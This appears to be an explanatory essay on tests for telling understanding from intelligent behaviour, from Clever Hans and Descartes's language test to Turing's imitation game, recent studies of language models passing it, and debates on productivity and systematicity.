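# How to tell a creature that understands from one that only behaves intelligently

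## What separates understanding from intelligent behaviour

Understanding is a thinker's grasp of what it says, perceives or does. Intelligent behaviour is what an observer can see, such as a right answer, a well-timed escape or the recovery of a nut buried under snow. In adult humans the two usually go together, so nobody needs to separate them. Whether they go together in animals, and lately in machines, is an open question, because a creature can do the right thing from instinct, habit or luck, or because somebody else is doing the thinking. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers and later psychologists have proposed tests to identify the creatures that understand. The tests differ in what a creature must do to pass and in what passing or failing would prove.

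### Clever Hans

In 1904 visitors came to a courtyard in northern Berlin to watch a horse named Hans answer questions. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for four years using wooden pins, a counting frame, bread and carrots. Hans answered mostly by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked him for two fifths plus one half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He spelled out words from a numbered table of letters, named musical notes and gave the date. Experienced teachers judged him level with a child of thirteen or fourteen. Von Osten charged no fee, and strangers could get right answers while he was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no trick.

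Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments that explained the horse's behaviour, which he ran with the Berlin psychologist Carl Stumpf in October and November 1904. Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans read numbers off cards correctly 98% of the time when the questioner could also see the card, but 8% of the time when only Hans could. For addition, two men each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that only he knew both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He also never seemed to look at the objects he was counting.

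So Pfungst watched the questioners. After asking a question, each one leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner jerked their head up slightly, and Hans stopped. These movements were involuntary and so small that onlookers who didn't know about them never noticed. Pfungst could get any number of taps by making the movements on purpose, and could make Hans fail by suppressing them. Hans was responding to the movements, while the questioner did the arithmetic.

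Von Osten believed his horse, Hans, was an *understander*, a creature or system that grasps what it says or does and acts on that grasp. Pfungst found what was once called a *brute*, an animal that, on the traditional view, perceives and reacts but does not think. A *mechanism* is a system whose behaviour we can explain fully by how its parts push and trigger one another, without mentioning beliefs or reasons. Pfungst did not reduce Hans to a mechanism, since his explanation relies on what the horse saw, remembered and wanted to eat. Many materialists think a human being is both a mechanism and an understander, but whether anything could be both is still disputed.

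Although he concluded that Hans could not add, his book ends by granting that animals have sensation and memory and feel fear, pleasure and pain. It says people owe them care for that reason. He rejected any return to the view of René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, that animals are machines without a mental life.

The converse is harder, because some philosophers hold that understanding requires consciousness, that is, having experiences. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The experience seems to deepen the understanding. But it may only be how a person gets the right mental picture, and the picture itself may be what deepens the understanding. The *feeling* of having understood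 is also a poor guide, since people often have it when they are wrong. A test for understanding can therefore ignore experience, and passing it would not show that a creature feels anything.

### Language models

The machines now in dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of stored numbers called *weights*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program compares these predictions with real text and gradually adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Further training, some of it based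 on people's ratings of answers, makes the model better at following instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The text a user types, called the *prompt*, is new input to the same function. If a user writes that her sister's name is Ruth, the model can produce the name as long as that sentence remains in the text it is processing. A new conversation starts without the sentence unless some software has stored it and adds it back. Changing the weights, by contrast, alters the function for every later conversation.

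Experts disagree about what AI systems understand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that they understand language in the way people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current AI is not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen (2026) compares these views in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* and thinks that such disputes often arise less from the facts than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. He notes that Hinton does not seem to define understanding explicitly.

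### Three things a test may claim

Someone who proposes a test of understanding may mean it as a *constitutive criterion*, so that passing is at least part of what it is to understand, as being unmarried is part of what it is to be a bachelor. They may instead make the weaker claim that passing is sufficient evidence of understanding, in the way that smoke is evidence of fire but isn't what fire consists of. Or they may claim only that understanding requires the tested ability, so that failing rules out understanding but passing leaves the question open.

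A single test can work on one of these readings and fail on another. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the matching entry in a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On an exam, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If the score constitutes understanding, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, which is hard to believe because nothing in the table expresses how distance depends on time. The exam also fails as sufficient evidence of understanding, because LOOK-UP passes it easily. It works fairly well as a necessary condition, because we would hesitate to say that a student understood Newton's law if he kept misapplying it, even if a scan somehow found the law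 encoded in his brain.

Asking about a time that is missing from the table helps to tell the two programs apart. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Success on new cases is better evidence of understanding than success on old ones, but it is still only evidence. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in having the right internal structure will also want to look inside the program, as they would with an imagined machine that held whole conversations using a table of stored replies.

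Pfungst's experiment had a gap of this kind, because correct answers to small sums would have ruled out cues from the questioner but not rote learning. He reasoned that if Hans gave right answers that nobody present knew, only a rational process could have produced them. But Stumpf counted only 45 sums of two whole numbers that come to ten or less, taking order into account, and a horse with a good memory might have learned them all. Some writers of the day attributed all of Hans's feats to memory. Pfungst was more careful about failure. In his plan for the experiments, a failure would show only that the horse depended on some outside stimulus, which he went on to find.

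### Errors in both directions

A test gives a *false positive* when something without understanding passes it, and a *false negative* when something with understanding fails it. Hans's public performances were a long run of false positives. They also hid a talent that nobody was looking for, his ability to see movements that a circus manager missed. Stumpf had not believed a horse could do this, because supposed experts had told him that horses see poorly.

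Language models have led to both errors, possibly on the same question. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs with stories in which, for example, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, could answer "chocolate", but such stories had long been in print, so it may have picked up the answer from its training text. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as though the character could not see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that it probably had no grasp of belief. Keller and Eisenmann report that a later group examined models' errors on his altered stories and found that many disappeared once the text stated facts such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. Much of the apparent ignorance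 about minds was therefore ignorance about physical things such as transparent bags. This makes the failures weaker evidence against understanding than they looked, though it does not establish that the original correct answers came from understanding.

To avoid false positives, animal psychologists use *Morgan's canon*, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 principle that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains it equally well. Jonathan Bennett argues in this spirit about vervet monkeys in *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988). Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney had played recordings of one monkey's alarm call when there was no danger. After a few false alarms, the other monkeys stopped responding normally to that kind of call from that individual. Seyfarth and Cheney offered this as preliminary evidence that vervets take the caller to have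 a mind, and sometimes to be lying. Bennett replied that the monkeys need only follow the rule "If it doesn't work, drop it", which governs the behaviour of almost all animals.

Because the canon always picks the lower explanation, its mistakes always credit the animal with too little. If a vervet did come to think its neighbour was a liar, it would ignore the neighbour's calls, exactly as the monkeys did, yet by the canon we would deny that it had the thought. The recordings alone support neither account over the other. Morgan saw part of this problem, and in a later edition he allowed the higher explanation where independent evidence shows that the animal has the faculty. The higher explanation can also be the simpler one. Bennett himself says that if an animal's expectations about another's behaviour became so many and so tangled that only a few beliefs about the other's thoughts and wants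 could bring order to them, we would have evidence that it had those beliefs.

Morgan's canon is most useful as a reason to run another experiment. Pfungst covered the horse's eyes and its score fell sharply, so his case didn't depend on assuming that horses have simple minds. He also warned against generalizing the result to other animals, since a horse that spends most of its life chained in a dark stall may be a poor guide to what animal minds can do.

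### What hangs on the answer

Most people treat animals worse than they treat one another, and those with a clear conscience about it must believe that some difference, usually intellect, justifies them. Bennett points out two risks in examining that difference closely. It may not exist, which is why he tells meat-eaters with a conscience that they study animal minds at their own risk. Or it may exist but not separate all humans from animals. Some people with severe disabilities do not surpass a chimpanzee intellectually, so a line drawn by intellect would group them with chimpanzees.

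In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, as Bennett reports, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote a generation or two after Descartes, held that people are distinguished by a rational soul, which is hidden. He thought any child of human parents might have one, however little its behaviour showed, because something might be blocking the soul's exercise. Even where this seemed unlikely, he thought it better to baptise and care for a being that lacks a rational soul than to slaughter one that has it. Leibniz is comparing the harm done by the two errors. His caution is the opposite of Morgan's, but the two are compatible because Morgan's rule is about what to believe, while Leibniz's is about what to do when in doubt.

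Bennett thinks the appeal to caution fails if the crucial difference is not hidden. If understanding shows in what a creature can do, and somebody plainly cannot do it, there is no doubt to be cautious about. The best alternative he can think of is that we owe these people special treatment because they belong to our species, much as I owe something to a friend because he is my friend, whatever his merits. This would justify the special treatment, but it gives a visitor of another species no reason to care for disabled humans. It also makes their claim on us depend on a relation, when many would say it rests on something about them. Their capacity to suffer is one such thing, but it does not separate them from other animals, as the line was meant to do.

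### The five tests

The first test is *conversation*, the capacity to reply aptly in words to whatever comes up, which Descartes thought no machine could ever do. The second is *productivity*, the capacity to form and grasp an unlimited number of new thoughts or sentences from a limited stock of parts. The third is *having reasons*, which means acting because one takes something to count in favour of the act. It is a serious question whether honeybees do this when they dance to signal where food is. The fourth is *learnability*, the capacity to acquire new knowledge or skill from experience or teaching. The fifth is *psychological curability*, the capacity to be freed of a faulty belief, habit or disorder through psychological means, above all words, instead of physical repair. The term is not established in philosophy or psychology. For example, a friend can talk a man out of the belief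 that he left the stove on, whereas a thermostat that reads four degrees too high has to be physically adjusted.

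## Conversation as the test: Descartes and Turing

In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argues that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of a monkey or some other animal without reason, we would have no way to tell it from the real animal. But he thinks two tests would distinguish a machine in human shape from a real person, however well it copied our actions.

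One of Descartes's tests is conversation. He could imagine a machine that utters words, even words that suit what somebody does to it. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged words in enough different ways to answer the sense of whatever anyone said to it, "as even the most stupid human beings can do". The quotation is from *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, a page that prints the passages in French and English and calls this the language test.

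Descartes's other test is the action test. He allowed that the machines might do some things as well as we do, or better, but he thought they would fail at others, which would show that they acted from the arrangement of their organs and without understanding. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He therefore thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all the situations of life as reason makes us act. In the usage of his time, this meant that such a machine was too unlikely to consider in practice, not that it would be a contradiction.

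Descartes applied the action test to animals too. Some animals are more skilful than people at a few tasks but show no skill at many others. If their skill came from a mind, he argued, they would have more mind than any of us and would outdo us at everything. He compared them to a clock, which has no mind but keeps time better than a person can. This inference is weak because it treats mind as a single power that improves performance at every task if it improves performance at any. People's skills are uneven too. A strong chess player may be hopeless at judging character, but we do not conclude that they play chess without thinking.

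### The argument from speech

The language test is the stronger of the two because it asks for so little brilliance. With the steps that Descartes leaves unstated filled in, the argument runs:

1. A machine does what it does because of how its parts are arranged, and it needs a separate arrangement for each kind of response.
2. There is no limit to what people may say to a speaker, and each remark calls for a reply that fits its sense.
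3. No machine could hold that many arrangements, so no machine can converse.
4. Human beings can converse, including those of very little intelligence.
5. Something besides the arrangement of their parts must explain their speech. Descartes holds that it is reason, which belongs to an immaterial soul.
6. No animal converses, though some have organs that can form the words. Animals therefore lack reason.

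The last step needs evidence, since an animal might have plenty to say but lack the organs to say it. Descartes points to magpies and parrots, which can pronounce words as we do but give no sign of thinking what they say. People born deaf and mute lack the usual means of speech, yet they invent signs that those who live with them come to understand. Speech organs are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for conversation, so they cannot explain the difference between people and animals.

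Descartes also compares animals with the least intelligent people. Speaking takes very little reason, he says, because even these people manage it. Animals of one species vary in ability just as people do, so if animals merely had less reason than we have, the best monkey or parrot ought to talk as well as the slowest child, or at least as well as a child with a damaged brain. None does, and Descartes concludes that animals have no reason at all. This follows only if speech comes automatically with a modest amount of reason. If speech depends on a special capacity that evolved only in humans, a monkey could reason a good deal and still say nothing. Descartes was later a little more cautious, writing in a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More that nobody can prove that animals have no thought, because the human mind does not reach into their hearts.

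### The sheep and the wolf

Early critics mostly attacked Descartes's claim about animals rather than what he said about speech. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian and logician, wrote the fourth set of objections to the *Meditations* (1641). In a passage Bennett quotes, he warned that people would find it hard to believe that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep run away without the help of any soul. The light would have to move the fibres of the optic nerve, and that motion would have to reach the brain and drive the "animal spirits", a fine fluid then thought to flow through the nerves, in just the way needed for flight. Descartes replied that human bodies do the same kind of thing, as when a falling man throws out his hands to protect his head without deciding to.

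Bennett thinks that neither Descartes, who held that the sheep was a mechanism, nor his contemporaries, who denied it, had a right to be sure. Spinoza saw a few years later that finding the idea incredible was not evidence against it while people knew so little anatomy. We now know that the brain is intricate at microscopic scale and works chemically, rather than by the pushes and pulls Descartes pictured. This makes a purely physical sheep much easier to believe in.

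Descartes's argument needs speech to be an exception to physical explanation. But the more a brain can do by chemistry, the more likely it is that all human behaviour, including speech, has a physical explanation. Bennett adds that dualists, who hold that the mind is distinct from the body, should also reject this exception, because it is not credible that mental facts fill gaps in physical chains of causes. He does agree with Descartes that we credit others with thoughts because of how they behave. Nobody has found another basis that looks remotely plausible.

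### What Cordemoy and Chomsky made of the test

Descartes used speech to separate people from machines and animals, but he assumed that other people have minds. Géraud de Cordemoy, a lawyer and follower of Descartes, questioned that assumption in his *Discours physique de la parole* (1668), where he asks how he can know that the human bodies around him have souls as he does. Words alone are not proof, he argues, because rocks return echoes and parrots repeat what they hear. For Cordemoy, speaking means answering the words one has heard with other words that suit them.

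Cordemoy therefore proposes to experiment on his neighbours. He will look for signs that have nothing to do with the state of their bodies or with keeping themselves alive, so cries of pain and hunger do not count. The signs should agree with those he has used to express his own thoughts, and should give him new ideas that bear on what he had in mind. Their signs and his should also form a long, connected sequence. If he finds all this, he says, it would be unreasonable not to believe that they are like him. Cordemoy thus specified what an examiner should listen for, and he applied the test to other people, as most of us do every day.

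Three centuries later, the linguist Noam Chomsky discussed both men in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He argued that they had noticed a real property of ordinary speech, which he named the *creative aspect of language use*. Speech is unbounded, in that people constantly say and understand things that are new to them, which they can do because of the way sentences combine words. Neither external stimuli nor bodily states control what people say. Shown a painting, one person may say "Dutch", another may say that it clashes with the wallpaper, and a third may ask about lunch. Yet speech is appropriate, since listeners can usually see how a remark fits the situation and might have made it themselves.

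The properties matter in combination because each is easy to produce without the others. A device that strings words together at random has unbounded output that doesn't depend on its surroundings, but it talks nonsense. Descartes's imagined machine, which cries out when somebody touches it, says something apt, but the touch determines what it says. Chomsky admitted that nobody can say exactly what makes speech appropriate, so a test of appropriateness must rely on a judge's sense of what fits. Alan Turing turned this part of the Cartesian test into a procedure.

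### Turing's imitation game

Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, described the imitation game in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). It starts as a parlour game without a computer. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The interrogator may ask them anything, and they type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. The woman tries to help the interrogator and may insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same.

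Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He offers this question as a replacement for whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures people usually quote belong to a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

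In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sum, and the witness pauses for half a minute before giving an answer that is wrong by a hundred. In another, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness objects that it wouldn't scan. Turing compared such questioning to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Descartes had also used parrots as an example of speech without understanding.

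Descartes said that no machine would ever converse, but Turing predicted that one soon would. Descartes held that only reason is a universal instrument, and that a machine needs a different arrangement of parts for each task. Turing answered that a digital computer is universal too. With enough storage and time, it can do the work of any other digital computer if somebody changes its stored instructions, with no change to its parts. He hoped to get the instructions by building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

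The two tests also have different requirements. Descartes's machine has to make sense, which it could do while admitting that it is a machine. Turing's machine has to pass for human, so it must hide abilities that people lack, as the slow, incorrect addition in his sample dialogue suggests. Descartes also took failure as evidence that a machine lacks reason, whereas Turing conceded that a machine might do badly at his imitation game and still do something worth calling thinking.

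It is less clear what Turing thought passing his test would prove. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads him as describing how people come to judge something intelligent, not what intelligence is. He cites Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. If Rapaport is right, Turing did not intend a pass to establish a hidden fact about the machine. Descartes did intend his tests to establish such a fact, and Chomsky has compared them to litmus paper, which changes colour because of a property of the liquid.

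### Machines that pass

Programs failed Turing's test for decades. Jones and Bergen (2024) made the first solid claim of success in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, using a simplified version in which each participant talked with a single partner for five minutes. Participants judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Their verdicts on GPT-4 were close to chance, but they could still distinguish it from real people to some extent.

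The same two researchers then ran the three-party version, which is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a human. They released their results in 2025 and published them in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses side by side on a split screen, then said which was the human. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator's messages could be at most 300 characters long. Software delayed the machine's replies according to their length.

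Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added facts about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also described a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would produce 50%.

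| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than chance in both groups, which means interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person in the same game. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing.

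Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the five-minute games, and interrogators still could not pick out the human.

These results easily exceed the threshold Turing predicted. He expected interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time, so the machine would win at least 30% of its games. Across the two groups, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this even with the minimal prompt. It is harder to say whether they meet his criterion, which compares the machine with a man posing as a woman, because Jones and Bergen ran no such games. They used a 50% win rate as their standard.

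A Finnish experiment from May 2026 addresses two further doubts, that the models pass only in English and that they pass only because researchers write their prompts. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the machine to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. They showed ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own prompt, to which they added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

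There were so few games that the judges' true success rate could be as high as about two in three. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human takes. The result still weakens that claim, because ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out.

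It is harder for a machine to pass as human in speech than in typed conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly.

### What a pass measures

The win rates in the table don't measure understanding. GPT-4.5's rate went from 36% to 73% with a different prompt, but its weights were the same, so whatever grasp of language it has was the same too. If the rates measured understanding, GPT-4o would understand no more than ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s. GPT-4o lost because it sounded like an AI system. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because it didn't sound like one, and one of them remarked that an AI would not be so rude.

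Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. That explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. It also fits how interrogators used their conversations, since they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One reason associated with correct verdicts was that a witness did not know something any AI would know.

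A model can win by tricks of style if the interrogators judge by style. Jones and Bergen think that tricks alone could not be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, but it is the interrogators who decide who seems more human. Style apparently did win in the Finnish games. Judges who relied on features of language, above all colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, while those who asked about memories, tastes and feelings did somewhat better than chance.

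Different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) used software to pick the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party experiment. People had picked correctly in 55% of the pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistics of word choice, did so in 89%. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one, so the persona misled it much as it misled people.

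A detector that recognises a machine by its word statistics would not have troubled Turing, who wanted an average interrogator and, in a 1952 broadcast, a jury with no expertise in machines. It matters even less for Descartes, because it does not show that the machine failed to respond to the meaning of a question, any more than a foreign accent shows that a speaker has misunderstood.

### Whether the models refute Descartes

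Descartes held that no machine can converse, and that whatever does converse thinks. Language models show that the first claim is false, at least for written conversation. Millions of people now ask them for advice, argue with them and get answers that fit what they said. Descartes' standard is lower than Turing's in that the machine need not pass for human and only has to converse as well as the least intelligent speaker. But it must also cope with anything that anyone might say, for as long as they care to talk, and in this respect his standard is higher. The interrogators who were best at spotting machines typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, so odd remarks may still expose a model as a machine, but that doesn't show that it cannot reply to the point.

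Descartes's argument fails at its first step, which assumes that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of response. A language model uses a single set of weights for all of them. The action test is separate, because typing well does not show that a machine can act well in every situation of life. Segersven and Henttonen recall an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model produced the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

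A defender of Descartes could reply that the models do not answer the *sense* of a question, because they do not grasp it. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating symbols he cannot read, makes this reply more appealing. But if answering the sense requires understanding by definition, nobody can tell from a conversation whether a speaker has done it, so conversation no longer works as a test.

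Chomsky's reading offers a better defence. A model's next word depends on the text before it and, usually, on a random draw, and a chatbot normally responds only when someone writes to it. That looks like control by stimuli with some randomness added, whereas a person may start talking about lunch in front of a painting. But an interrogator who has just asked a question cannot observe this difference, and if Bennett is right about the brain, causes may fix what people say too.

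A thing that converses without thinking would refute Descartes's inference from speech to thought, but people disagree about whether language models are such things. The models have, however, removed his reason for the inference, which was his belief that no arrangement of parts could explain speech. One arrangement of parts now does explain it, so anyone who wants to keep the inference needs a new argument.

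Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that systems like ChatGPT understand, believe and want things. They start with plain descriptions of what a model does, such as answering a question or making a suggestion, and take them literally. Answering questions normally requires knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and acting on suggestions and plans implies intention. They leave consciousness out of the argument. Some object that a model merely predicts the next word, but Cappelen and Dever reply that describing how a model works does not show what it fails to do. They add that people also make mistakes and make things up, and we do not deny that people think.

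Rapaport rejects Descartes's limit on machines because he accepts that they might one day think, but he does not accept that current models do. He distinguishes credulous judges, who chat with a system and take it at face value, from incredulous ones, who test it against a list of what intelligence requires. His own list has eighteen entries, including acting without a prompt, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He thinks current models pass only with credulous judges. In practice, he considers our habit of trusting models more important than the question of what they "really" are, and he thinks people should be as sceptical of models' output as they should be of one another's.

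His advice about trust holds whichever side is right about thought, because a speaker can understand something without telling the truth about it. His confidence that models lack intelligence is less secure. He warns that they advance almost daily and may already do some of what he says they cannot. Several of his entries also concern what goes on inside a system, which by his own account a judge does not see. Cappelen and Dever's argument has a gap too. In people, answering a question goes with knowledge because of everything else people can do, and a model that answers just as well may lack those other abilities. An interrogator can test for some of them in conversation, for instance by checking whether someone who follows one sentence can also follow others built from the same words.

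## Productivity: unlimited thoughts from a limited stock

Someone who understands "Ann loves Bob" can normally understand "Bob loves Ann" without another lesson, and will follow "Carol believes that Ann loves Bob" on first hearing it. Productivity is the capacity to form and grasp endless new thoughts or sentences from limited parts. It is the unbounded side of what Chomsky called the creative aspect of language use. *Systematicity* is the fact that whoever can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.

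A toy language has ten names and five transitive verbs, such as "loves" and "fears". A basic sentence consists of a name, a verb and a name, which gives 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences, counting oddities like "Ann fears Ann". A second rule makes a new sentence by putting a name and "believes that" in front of any sentence. There are 5,000 sentences with one such layer, 50,000 with two, and 500 × 10ⁿ with *n*. The rule is *recursive*, meaning that it applies to its own results, so *n* has no upper limit. A speaker of this language needs to know only sixteen expressions and two rules.

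Systematicity and productivity can each occur without the other. Without the belief rule, the toy language is perfectly systematic but has only 500 sentences. Conversely, a creature might be able to think that Ann loves Bob, that Carol believes that Ann loves Bob, that Carol believes that Carol believes it, and so on without end, but be unable to think that Bob loves Ann. It would be productive but hardly systematic. Systematicity is easier to test, because a few trials can show whether a creature copes with a rearrangement, while no number of trials can show that its capacity is unlimited.

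### Davidson on learnable languages

In "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" (1965), the American philosopher Donald Davidson used productivity to set a condition on any language that people can learn. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Speakers of a natural language can understand an unlimited number of sentences that differ in meaning.
2. Each new word or rule takes some time to learn, people are mortal, and nobody suddenly starts to intuit what sentences mean without any rule.
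3. If a language had infinitely many expressions whose meanings a learner could not work out from other expressions, there would always be sentences left that the learner did not understand.
4. People do learn natural languages. These languages must therefore have finitely many basic meaningful parts, and the meaning of each sentence must depend on its parts.

Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, inserts the word "minimum" into the second premise. The argument needs it because a learner who spent an hour on the first word, half an hour on the second, a quarter of an hour on the third and so on would know infinitely many words after two hours.

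Ludwig also shows that three rules can cover an endless supply of expressions. In his fragment of French, "Marie" refers to Mary and "Jean" refers to John. The third rule is that putting "la mère de" in front of any referring expression produces a phrase that refers to the mother of whatever that expression refers to. A reader can interpret "la mère de la mère de Jean" from the inside out. "Jean" refers to John, "la mère de Jean" to John's mother, and the whole phrase to her mother. This works without an object for "la mère de" itself to stand for, and adding one would not help, because nobody can work out from a list of objects how to combine them.

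Davidson's first premise, that speakers could understand infinitely many sentences, is hard to defend. No one has ever understood more than a finite number, so the premise goes beyond anything we can observe. Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*, says that assuming it begs the question, but he also mentions that a very large finite number may serve as well. If the toy language had 1,000 names and 100 verbs, and allowed one "believes that" per sentence, it would have 100 billion sentences with one layer of belief. A pupil could learn the rules in an afternoon, but would need more than 3,000 years to learn those sentences at one per second.

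Davidson's conclusion is also weaker than the one many readers took him to have proved, that natural languages are *compositional*, meaning that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Pagin points out that learners need only a method for working out meanings, which could also use the words themselves. The sentence "The word 'dog' has three letters" becomes false if "hound" replaces "dog", however close the two words are in meaning, yet nobody has trouble understanding either version. When Pagin raised the matter with Davidson in the 1990s, Davidson replied that he had always taken compositionality as given. On Pagin's reading, the 1965 paper requires a theory of meaning to show how knowing a finite number of things lets a speaker understand every sentence. *Davidson on learnable languages* (*Mind*, 1978) disputes even this,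 arguing that Davidson had not shown that we need a theory built on finitely many basic parts to explain how people learn to speak.

### From sentences to thoughts

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1923 that thoughts must have parts, as sentences do. A few syllables can convey a thought that nobody has had before, and Frege held that this would be impossible unless the parts of the sentence corresponded to parts of the thought.

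The British philosopher Gareth Evans turned this idea into a condition on thinking, the *generality constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). To think that *a* is *F*, he held, is to exercise two separable capacities. One is the capacity to think of *a*, which the thinker could also use to think that *a* is *G* or *H*. The other is a conception of what it is to be *F*, which the thinker could also apply to *b* or *c*. If a child can think that the cat is wet and that the ball is red, she must be able to think that the ball is wet. Evans considered this ability part of what it is to have a thought, so a creature that could think of wetness only in connection with the cat would not have the thought that the cat is wet.

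Philosophers disagree about how general the capacity has to be. *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's strong version of the requirement and defends a weaker one. On the strong version, anyone who can think that seven is prime and that the soup is cold must also be able to think that the soup is prime. But someone who can make no sense of the soup's being prime may still understand the other two thoughts.

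"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, made systematicity central to a dispute about neural networks. They argued against *connectionism*, the attempt to explain the mind by networks of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through weighted connections. They wanted to show that the mind works on structured symbols, as a conventional computer does. Fodor called this inner system of symbols the *language of thought*.

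Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued from productivity that a finite mind can have unlimited thoughts only if it builds complex representations out of simpler ones. Connectionists such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that human thought is unlimited, and gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory. People do better with more time or with a pencil and paper, which would be strange if they lacked the relevant knowledge, and they easily follow long sentences like those in the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, where each new clause attaches to the one before. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the connectionist accepts an idealisation about what people could do with unlimited memory.

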